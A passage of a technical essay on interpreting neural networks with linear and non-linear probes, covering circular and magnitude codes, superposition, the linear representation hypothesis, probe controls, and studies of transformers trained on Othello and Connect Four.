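All three codes identify the state completely, so they contain the same information about the reward. A single hidden unit is enough to convert the first code into the second, since $xy = \text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ when $x$ and $y$ are bits. A network could therefore encode the reward non-linearly at one layer and linearly at the next.

We learn little about the reward in particular from the two successes. If the codes of some states are linearly independent, as with the random codes for the corridor, a linear probe can decode any function defined on those states. A probe's offset acts like an extra activation that is always 1. With that activation included, the code $(x, y, xy)$ gives the four states linearly independent vectors, so a linear probe can match any reward defined on the two bits.

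The states' codes can be independent only if there are at least as many activations as states, counting the offset as an activation. With 512 activations, a linear probe can therefore fit any function of up to 513 states if their codes are independent. With more states, the fit to random labels worsens gradually. For example, if 1,000 states have codes in general position and random labels, the probe explains on average 512/999 of the variance in the labels, an R-squared of 0.51, on the states used to fit it.

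### Different targets in the same code

A code can also make one function of the environment linear and a closely related one non-linear. In the corridor network whose only activation, $h$, is the position, the logarithm of the value is exactly linear, since $\log_2 V = h - 3$, but the value itself is not. The best straight line for $V$ has an R-squared of 0.92. The reward is also non-linear. It is 0 at positions 0 to 2 and 1 at position 3, and its best line, $-0.2 + 0.3h$, predicts 0.7 at position 3 and has an R-squared of 0.60.

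| Target | Positions | $\gamma$ | R-squared of a linear fit to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 4 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| $V$ | 4 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| $V$ | 10 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Reward | 4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| $\log V$ | 4 or 10 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the rows for $V$, R-squared changes with the environment even though the kind of code stays the same. Raising the discount factor to 0.9 makes the values rise more evenly and the fit almost perfect, while a corridor of ten positions lowers R-squared to 0.64. An R-squared of 0.92 is therefore not enough to show that a network encodes $V$ linearly, because a network that encodes only the position can reach it.

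Probabilities raise the same problem. When a network ends in a softmax, its last activations linearly encode the logits (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities), but generally not the probabilities. With two outcomes, the probability of the first is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its logit minus the logit of the second. Raising $z$ from 0 to 1 increases this probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising $z$ from 5 to 6 increases it only from 0.993 to 0.998. A linear MDP requires the probabilities themselves to be linear in the features, so a good softmax predictor does not necessarily provide such features.

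If an agent outputs action values through a linear last layer, the values it predicts can always be decoded linearly from that layer's input. A linear probe there can test only whether the predictions are accurate. Finding a linear encoding several layers earlier would be more informative.

### Circular codes

Some quantities do not fit on a line because they have no first or last value. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then grouped directions with high cosine similarity. Some groups represented the days of the week or the months of the year, arranged in order around a circle.

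If $\alpha$ numbers the days from 0 to 6, an ideal circular code is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

If a network encodes the days of the week as points on a circle, a linear probe can recover each point's two coordinates exactly. The best linear probe for the day number has an R-squared of only 0.66, because the number jumps from 6 back to 0 while the code moves just one more step around the circle. Moving forward by one day rotates the circle, which is a linear operation. In a ring-shaped environment, this code would therefore make the transition to the next position linear, but a linear probe could not recover the position number exactly. Engels and colleagues call such features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but non-linear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

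They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then fitted a linear probe from the five main directions of variation to the circle, moved the activation to the point for another day, and set everything outside the circle to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector.

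Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B has circular codes for months but does not add by rotating them. To find the month six months after August, it computes $6 + 8 = 14$ using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-10 addition, and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with a successful intervention on the circle, because later layers could read the starting month from the circle and do the addition elsewhere.

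Researchers also disagree about whether positions between the days on the circle represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's code slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a late-to-early direction outside the circle changed it by 1.8 hours.

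Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the code behaves like seven separate states. They acknowledge that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour. It does show that when a smooth curve passes through the codes of observed states, the points between those codes need not represent intermediate states.

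### Codes by magnitude

A network can store several quantities in the same direction at different scales. Imagine a grid with ten columns and ten rows, both numbered from 0 to 9, and one activation

$$h = 10 \times \text{column} + \text{row}$$

The last digit of $h$ gives the row exactly. But if all cells are equally common, a linear probe for the row has an R-squared of 1/101, about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the column. A non-linear probe could in principle recover both, although one with few hidden units would fit the row poorly because the row rises from 0 to 9 ten times as $h$ increases.

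Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a version of this scheme in trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that carry a single activation vector from one step to the next. The networks read up to nine random tokens from an alphabet of 30 and then repeated them, so the vector had to hold the whole sequence. Every network repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences exactly.

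To find out how the networks stored the tokens, the researchers swapped parts of the vector between sequences and checked whether the output changed as predicted. They first looked for a separate linear subspace for the token at each position, then for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. In a third test, they checked whether a token's position is encoded by the scale of its vector. They replaced a token by subtracting its learned vector and adding the new token's, both multiplied by a factor for that position. The table gives the share of sequences that came out as predicted.

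| Size of the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scale for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the interventions on scale worked. The gates that admit new input close gradually and together as the sequence goes on, so each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. In the largest network, different gates close sharply at different positions, which gives each token its own subspace. A search for subspaces succeeded in equally small networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input, so its failure in the two smallest networks is probably not due to a limitation of the search method.

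The bottom row also shows that editing by scale works in the largest networks, even though they have separate linear subspaces. So a successful edit shows that one description of the encoding is good enough to control the output, but another may work as well.

Products, as in the two-bit example, are a simpler kind of non-linear encoding. If the network encodes two quantities along separate directions, their product is generally not linearly decodable. The black-and-white labels in Othello are an example, since a disc's colour depends on the combination of "mine or yours" and whose turn it is.

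### Why superposition can still be linear

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are not perpendicular. It may seem incompatible with a linear encoding, because the features interfere with each other. But the activation vector is still a weighted sum of fixed directions. Writing $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ for its direction, scaled to length 1, we have

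$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i, \qquad v_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The last sum is the interference. It stays small if few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

For example, three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, so that $v_i \cdot v_j = -0.5$. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative numbers and recovers the features exactly. A linear probe cannot, and if each feature is active in 10 per cent of inputs and no two are ever active together, the best linear probe for any one of them has an R-squared of 0.74. A probe gap can therefore appear even when the network writes each feature along a single direction, so a gap does not prove that the encoding is non-linear.

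Circular features also fit this account. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of many low-dimensional features, that some of these features need a plane or a larger subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from examples such as the Othello board. In the version that Csordás and colleagues discuss, it claims that networks represent features as directions and that each feature is one-dimensional. Features encoded by magnitude contradict the first claim, and features encoded on a circle contradict the second. Csordás and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which networks encode some concepts linearly, from a strong form, in which they encode all concepts linearly. The small GRUs are a counterexample only to the strong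 form.

Much of the case for the hypothesis is informal. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a speculative blog post, lists some evidence: linear probes often work, researchers can often remove a concept by erasing a linear subspace, and the weight changes from separate rounds of fine-tuning can be added together. It suggests that gradient descent finds linear functions more easily and that linear codes generalise better. A commenter argues that linear codes should also be more robust under superposition, where many features share a space. If a later layer reads a feature $f$ linearly, interference of size $\epsilon$ shifts the result by $\epsilon$ whatever the value of $f$. If the layer instead responds to $f^2$, the shift is $2f\epsilon + \epsilon^2$, which depends on $f$.

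The commenter suspects that a proof exists but does not give one. The small GRUs did not match the prediction, because they encoded tokens by magnitude even though they had to hold up to nine at once in very little space.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues from the architecture of transformers. Attention heads move information between tokens through linear maps, and another linear map turns the final residual stream into logits. The paper's central theorem states that if a linear map of this kind can read a feature in every context, the relevant part of the activation must lie in a subspace that does not depend on the context.

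The theorem assumes much of what it appears to explain, because its definition of a "communicable" feature already requires that some fixed weights recover the feature, or a function of it, from the activations. The proof builds the subspace from those weights, but does not show that the features a network relies on are communicable. MLP layers can compute products and thresholds from their inputs, and attention heads compute attention scores by multiplying activations from two tokens. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not cover features used to route attention, and that they have not determined when the subspace shrinks to a single direction.

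Their experiment on the output layer is better evidence. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. With other random seeds, some networks developed circular codes for the numbers, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those networks. So gradient descent does not always produce a linear encoding when the output layer does not need one. This is a single small task, but agents can also have non-linear output networks, and then the architecture does not guarantee that the layers below encode $V$ or $Q$ linearly.

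Linear methods may also seem successful because researchers notice only the linear features and miss the rest, a possibility the blog post itself raises. One reply to it cites work in which a concept erased with one non-linear method could still be recovered with another. Saurez and colleagues found evidence of linear structure without training a probe. They used the activation for a word such as "France" as a direction to classify descriptions that never mention the word. For six classes of animals, this was 84 per cent accurate in Llama 3 8B but only 25 per cent in GPT-2 Small, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Both figures come from the best attention head in each model, so they show that some heads have this structure, but not how common it is.

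## What linear and non-linear probes can show

Researchers usually infer that a network encodes a quantity non-linearly from a probe gap, which means that a non-linear probe predicts the quantity from the activations better than a linear probe does. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. On held-out data, a non-linear probe predicts the quantity better than a linear probe.
2. The non-linear probe did not compute the quantity from other variables that the network encodes linearly.
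3. The gap does not depend on how the researchers described the quantity.
4. The gap does not come from regularisation or from the number of training examples.
5. Therefore, the network encodes the quantity non-linearly.

"Held-out data" often means new visits to states the probe was trained on, and a probe can store an answer for each of those states. Non-linear probes have more weights, so they can store more answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 states with random labels, the linear probe has an R-squared of 0.51, while a non-linear probe with enough hidden units can match every label. Both probes keep these scores on new visits to the same states, so the non-linear probe can score about 0.49 higher even though the labels have nothing to do with the network.

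The non-linear probe may also have computed the answer itself. In the example with two bits, a non-linear probe can compute the reward from $x$ and $y$, even if the network never does. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. The non-linear probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, and the linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesise that the non-linear probe had itself combined a marker for plurals with a separate marker for proper nouns.

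Describing the target differently can entirely remove the gap between linear and non-linear probes. In the corridor network that encodes only the position, there is a gap for $V$ but not for $\log V$. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance, and the second description may be more natural because Newton's law uses the square.

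Whether a linear or non-linear probe is more accurate can depend on how they are regularised, too. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. In place of a linear probe they used a bilinear one, which scored each pair of words by multiplying their activations together with a matrix of weights. With default settings, the bilinear probe was 89.0 per cent accurate and a probe with one hidden layer was 92.3 per cent accurate. After they tuned the regularisation of both, the bilinear probe was slightly ahead, at 91.0 per cent against 90.5, although a probe with two hidden layers still reached 92.8.

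Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about what the activations determine. Finding out what later layers use requires an intervention. The argument comes up again with Chen and colleagues' Connect Four transformer, which also shows a probe gap.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs that it encloses between itself and another disc of the same colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. A version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves had an illegal top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for a version trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained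 one.

Memorising games could not explain this performance. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it, and the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of errors at each layer.

| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Non-linear, untrained network | Non-linear, championship games | Non-linear, random games |
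|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

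Training the network hardly helped the linear probes, but it reduced the non-linear probes' error rate from about 26 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

The result from the untrained network seemed to support them. Its activations contain traces of the moves, but the non-linear probe could not recover the board from those traces, so training must have added something. But this control does not show what the probe computed from the trained network's activations. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were almost perfect on the same network.

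It is easy to derive why the labels mattered. For one square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move, −1 if it belongs to the opponent and 0 if the square is empty. Let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour $c$, with 1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, is then

$$c = m\,t$$

A black disc that stays in place is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so $m$ changes sign every move while the disc's colour stays the same. A linear probe for colour uses the same weights on both players' turns, so a weight on $m$ that gives the right colour on black's turns gives the wrong one on white's.

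The covariance of $c$ with $m$ is the average of $m^2 t$, which is zero if the square is full equally often on black's and white's turns. The covariance of $c$ with $t$ is the average of $m t^2 = m$, which is zero if "mine" and "yours" are equally common. When both conditions hold, a least-squares probe for colour gives both variables a weight of zero, as with the two bits.

Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can still separate empty from full squares, with 98.9 per cent accuracy directly after the first layer's attention heads. On average over a game, about 47 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest at random would therefore be right about 0.47 + 0.53/2 = 73.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes for colour did about this well or slightly better, with 75 per cent accuracy in Nanda and colleagues' table and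 nearly 80 in the earlier study.

A non-linear probe can do the multiplication, because for these values of $m$ and $t$

$$m\,t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|m+t| - |m-t|\big), \qquad |z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$$

A probe with four hidden units per square can therefore compute the colour from linear encodings of ownership and whose turn it is. If the network encoded both variables linearly and the probe multiplied them, we would expect the original result. Fitting one linear probe to positions on black's turns and another to positions on white's could also have revealed the linear code without new labels, because colour equals ownership up to a sign when the player to move is fixed.

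Another weakness of the original study is that Li, Hopkins and colleagues split the pairs of activations and labels at random, not by game, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and the validation data. Consecutive positions share most of their discs, which could help a probe that memorizes examples. This probably did not cause the gap between the linear and non-linear probes, because the non-linear probe could also have memorized examples from the untrained network, yet it beat the linear probe there by only one or two points. Nanda and colleagues tested their linear probes on 1,000 separate games.

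### Later studies of Othello

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier to predict the board without the network's activations, using features that record which player placed each disc but ignore all flips. It was 80 per cent accurate for black, white and empty. The linear probe for colour reached only 74 per cent in his analysis, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks flips. For "mine" and "yours", a classifier using the same features reached 81 per cent and a linear probe reached 99 per cent, which is evidence that the activations linearly encode the effect of flips.

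In the same analysis, the non-linear probe for colour closed 45 per cent of the distance between 80 per cent and perfect accuracy, so its accuracy was about 89 per cent. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had reached over 98 per cent. The gap between linear and non-linear probes can therefore vary considerably with the choice and training of the non-linear probe.

The linear code also appears in other networks. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on Othello, on variants with altered rules or scrambled move names, and on mixtures of games. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in all of them, though less well in early layers and in networks trained on mixtures. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that even transformers with one layer and one attention head encode the board linearly, and that the encoding grows stronger with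 depth.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves and examined whether they had learned the layout of the board. It presents its results as more direct evidence that they do, but the results do not settle whether the models encode the contents of the squares linearly. The paper also describes the original linear probes as close to random. This is true if "random" means an untrained network, but always guessing "empty" would have been wrong about 53 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as those probes.

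### What each control rules out

Most controls keep one possible source of a probe's score and remove the others. If the probe then scores much lower, the remaining source was not enough to explain the original score. Testing on held-out states instead removes only the stored answers, so a probe that still scores well did not depend on them.

| Control | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
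| Shuffled labels | Each example gets the label of another | The score is due to chance or to a leak in the evaluation |
| Random inputs | New random vectors replace the activations | The frequencies of the labels are enough |
| Untrained network | Random weights replace the trained ones | The input and the architecture are enough |
| Raw input or recent history | The probe reads the input directly | The answer is easy to compute without the network |
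| Control task | Each state gets a fixed random label | The probe stores an answer for each state |
| Held-out states | The probe meets only unfamiliar states | The probe stores an answer for each state |

Shuffling the targets is a weak test on its own. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled its targets ten times and reported 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the average error on shuffled targets. If the errors are squared and the probe trained on shuffled targets learns only to predict the average, this is ordinary R-squared. A probe that memorizes an answer for every state also passes the test, because shuffling breaks the link between state and label that memorizing requires. Random inputs have a similar weakness if every example gets a new random vector, since the probe then can't memorize answers by state. It can if each state keeps a fixed random vector, as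 the corridor with random codes showed.

An untrained network can be a strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for part of speech was 96.3 per cent accurate on an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 per cent on the two trained layers. Researchers also have to fit the probe properly for the baseline to be useful. In Nanda and colleagues' table, a linear probe on an untrained network is only 34 to 37 per cent accurate, which is too low to be a useful baseline because always answering "empty" would be more accurate. A later section describes a benchmark of networks trained on hidden Markov processes that also uses untrained networks as a control.

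For the raw input, Garg proposes a scale with two reference points. The floor is the highest R-squared that some restricted part of the input allows, and the ceiling is the highest that the full input allows. If the probe's R-squared is $R_H^2$, the share of the distance that it covers is

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor can be very high for the values of an MDP. In the family of corridors where a step right succeeds with probability $p$, suppose $p$ is 0.5 or 1, and both settings of $p$ and all four positions are equally common. Predicting the average value for each position then gives an R-squared of 0.974. If the agent's history reveals $p$ exactly, a perfect score is possible, and a probe that scores 0.98 covers only about a quarter of the distance from 0.974 to 1. Probing for $p$ itself is a better test of whether a network takes $p$ into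 account.

The ceiling matters when researchers compare probe scores across environments. Garg trained transformers to estimate an average effect from several studies without telling them how much the true effects varied between studies. When he made the studies noisier, the probe's R-squared for a statistic that depends on this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data were less informative, not because the encoding was worse. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the available range rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

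### Control tasks and description length

The control tasks in the table come from Hewitt and Liang. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

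| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one, so its slight advantage may come from memorisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to regularise such probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. A smaller hidden layer, weight decay or, for part-of-speech tagging, fewer training examples did improve it.

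In an MDP, a control task can assign each state a random value that stays the same on every visit. A probe can beat chance on this task only by memorizing the values of the states in its training data. Testing a probe on held-out states rules out success by memorization more directly than comparing it with the control.

Selectivity also depends on the network, because a probe can learn random labels more easily from a layer that makes the word or state easy to recognise. Hewitt and Liang found selectivity of 31.4 for ELMo's second layer and 26.0 for its first, and suggest that the second layer makes word identity harder to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe was 74 per cent accurate on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's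 other tests suggested the opposite.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender divides the data into blocks. The first block of $t_1$ labels is sent without a probe, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. With $\theta_i$ for the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

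$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $S$ is the number of blocks. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well has a long code, even if its final accuracy is high. On ELMo's word vectors, a non-linear probe was more accurate for random tags than for real parts of speech, at 96.3 against 93.7 per cent. The code for the random tags was nonetheless much longer, at 302 thousand bits against 173 thousand. In a separate experiment, a trained layer was only 2.1 points more accurate than a random one, but the random layer needed about half as many bits again. Voita and Titov also report that code lengths, unlike accuracies, were stable across probe sizes and random seeds.

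None of these controls would have caught the mistake in Othello. Almost every board after the opening is new, so a probe could not learn a random label for each one, and the non-linear probe for colour would therefore appear highly selective. The rule $c = mt$ works equally well on held-out boards, and it is short, so it should not need an unusually long code.

A more direct test would be to train the non-linear probe to predict a product that the network has no obvious reason to compute, such as the ownership of one corner times the ownership of the opposite corner. If the probe predicts this product as well as it predicts colour, its success with colour is no evidence that the network computes colour.

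### How hard the target is to compute

A probe is more likely to have computed its target itself if the target is easy to compute. Work on representation complexity studies how large a circuit or network must be to compute the transitions, rewards, best policy or best values of an MDP from its states. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructed MDPs whose transitions and rewards are simple, but whose optimal action values at the first step no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. (Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.) Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider this gap in complexity too small, because ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers can still represent those values.

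Their own construction uses 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A formula consists of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The state contains the formula, the current assignment and a step counter. The agent can give up at the first step and receive a reward of 0.5 at the end. Otherwise, it sets the variables one by one and receives 1 if the final assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if not.

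Each transition changes at most one variable and the counter. Computing the reward only requires checking the clauses, which can be done in parallel. The value of the starting state under the best policy is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0.5 if not, so computing it means solving the 3-SAT problem. Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal action values and the optimal policy at the first step is NP-complete, so a fast general method for them would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

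In the paper's other main example, the state contains a logical circuit, each action evaluates one gate, and the agent is rewarded when the circuit outputs 1. The transitions, rewards and best policy are simple, but computing the optimal value is P-complete. A computer can do it in a reasonable number of steps, but most researchers believe that running many steps in parallel cannot greatly speed up such problems. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the simple quantities in both examples but not the hard ones, if standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP are true.

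A probe with one hidden layer is such a network. Given only the state, it could not compute these values for every formula or circuit as the problem grows. If a probe predicted them accurately from activations on new and difficult instances, the probed network must have done most of the computation. In the corridor, by contrast, a small probe can easily compute $V = 2^{h-3}$ from the position.

In these constructions, $P$ and $R$ are the easiest quantities for a probe to compute from the state, so a successful non-linear probe for transitions or rewards is weaker evidence about the network than one for values. This order does not hold in every MDP, because with a constant reward the values are trivial to compute however complicated the transitions are.

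A probe may still succeed in practice, because the theorems concern the hardest instances as the problem grows, whereas an experiment has a fixed size and a particular distribution of states. For example, Feng and Zhong's formulas have as many clauses as variables, and large random formulas of this kind almost always have a solution, so a probe that always predicts 1 would nearly always be right. Values late in an episode can also be easy to predict, since the action value at the last step is the reward.

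The same limits apply to the network under study. If it has a fixed number of layers and computes the value in a single pass, it cannot get every instance right either, so its activations contain at best an approximation of the value. The theorems also do not establish whether the network encodes that approximation linearly. The network could do all the difficult computation and linearly encode two factors that the probe must still multiply to get the result.

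### When a linear probe reads a correlate

A linear probe can also mislead by succeeding when the network linearly encodes only something correlated with the target. For example, a probe for $V$ reached an R-squared of 0.92 on a network that encodes only the position in the corridor. Garg found a similar problem with probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a language model's activations. The published probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, but a classifier that only counted short sequences of characters and words in the conversations reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the model represents the attributes or only the words that reveal them.

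One remedy is to shuffle labels only among examples that share the suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper compares the real probes with probes trained on labels shuffled within each position. All 50 real probes scored higher, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

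The same control would work for the family of corridors. If a probe for $V$ uses only the position, shuffling the values within each position leaves its R-squared at about 0.97. If it also uses $p$, it should score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Another remedy is to test the probe on data where the correlate no longer predicts the target. Garg did this with probes for whether a statement is true. For statements that compare two numbers, wording alone was enough to predict truth with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy. A classifier trained on that wording did no better than chance on statements about Spanish–English translations, while probes trained on the number comparisons were 97 per cent accurate on the translations. For a game-playing agent, the suspected correlate might be the time elapsed in the episode, because values often rise as a rewarded goal gets closer. A researcher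 could train the probe on ordinary episodes and test it on episodes that begin next to the goal, where the value is high from the first step.

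## Action values in a transformer trained on Connect Four

Chen and colleagues investigated whether a transformer encodes the parameters of an MDP, and compared linear and non-linear probes to find out in what form. They used Connect Four, in which two players take turns dropping discs into a board of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest empty row of its column, and the first player to line up four of their own discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins.

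### The games and the probes

The researchers generated two sets of a million games each. For one set, they trained nine pairs of deep Q-learning agents, which use a neural network to estimate the action value of every column. Each pair played a million games while it learned, and the researchers kept roughly the last 111,000 from each pair. The agents chose the column with the highest estimated value, except for 10 per cent of the time, when they made a random move.

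In the other set, both players used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations. They ran 100 playouts before each move and chose the column with the highest win rate. The win rates also estimate action values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Q-learning values are much larger, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate.

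They then trained 12 transformers, with eight layers and 512 activations per layer, to predict how a game continues. Half of the transformers received the coordinates of each disc and the other half received only its column. The paper calls these inputs states and actions, although a "state" here is the position of one disc, not the whole board. The two inputs contain the same information, because the number of discs already in a column determines the row of the next one. They trained three transformers for each of the four combinations of player type and input type.

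The researchers picked one random move from each of 679,000 games and stored the activations from which the transformer predicts that move. They trained probes on these activations to predict the seven values that the player used to choose the move. Taking one move per game keeps consecutive positions out of the training and test data; the first Othello study did not do this. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on random vectors with entries drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

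The table gives the mean squared error on the test data. "L" stands for the linear probe and "N" for the non-linear one.

| Layer | Q-learning, coordinates: L | N | Q-learning, columns: L | N | Tree search, coordinates: L | N | Tree search, columns: L | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 528.6 | 514.0 | 496.2 | 493.5 | 0.0419 | 0.0411 | 0.0420 | 0.0416 |
| 2 | 494.1 | 362.2 | 475.2 | 395.8 | 0.0323 | 0.0206 | 0.0341 | 0.0269 |
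| 3 | 477.5 | 338.4 | 465.1 | 357.3 | 0.0290 | 0.0196 | 0.0309 | 0.0224 |
| 4 | 469.5 | 328.5 | 462.5 | 340.8 | 0.0273 | 0.0191 | 0.0297 | 0.0205 |
| 5 | 467.2 | 327.2 | 462.3 | 343.0 | 0.0270 | 0.0191 | 0.0285 | 0.0202 |
| 6 | 466.1 | 327.9 | 461.9 | 346.1 | 0.0269 | 0.0189 | 0.0275 | 0.0196 |
| 7 | 466.3 | 328.6 | 461.4 | 345.9 | 0.0270 | 0.0190 | 0.0267 | 0.0195 |
| 8 | 467.8 | 328.8 | 462.4 | 348.8 | 0.0272 | 0.0191 | 0.0261 | 0.0195 |
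| Random vectors | 1306.6 | 1224.5 | 1306.6 | 1224.5 | 1.4103 | 1.4259 | 1.4103 | 1.4259 |

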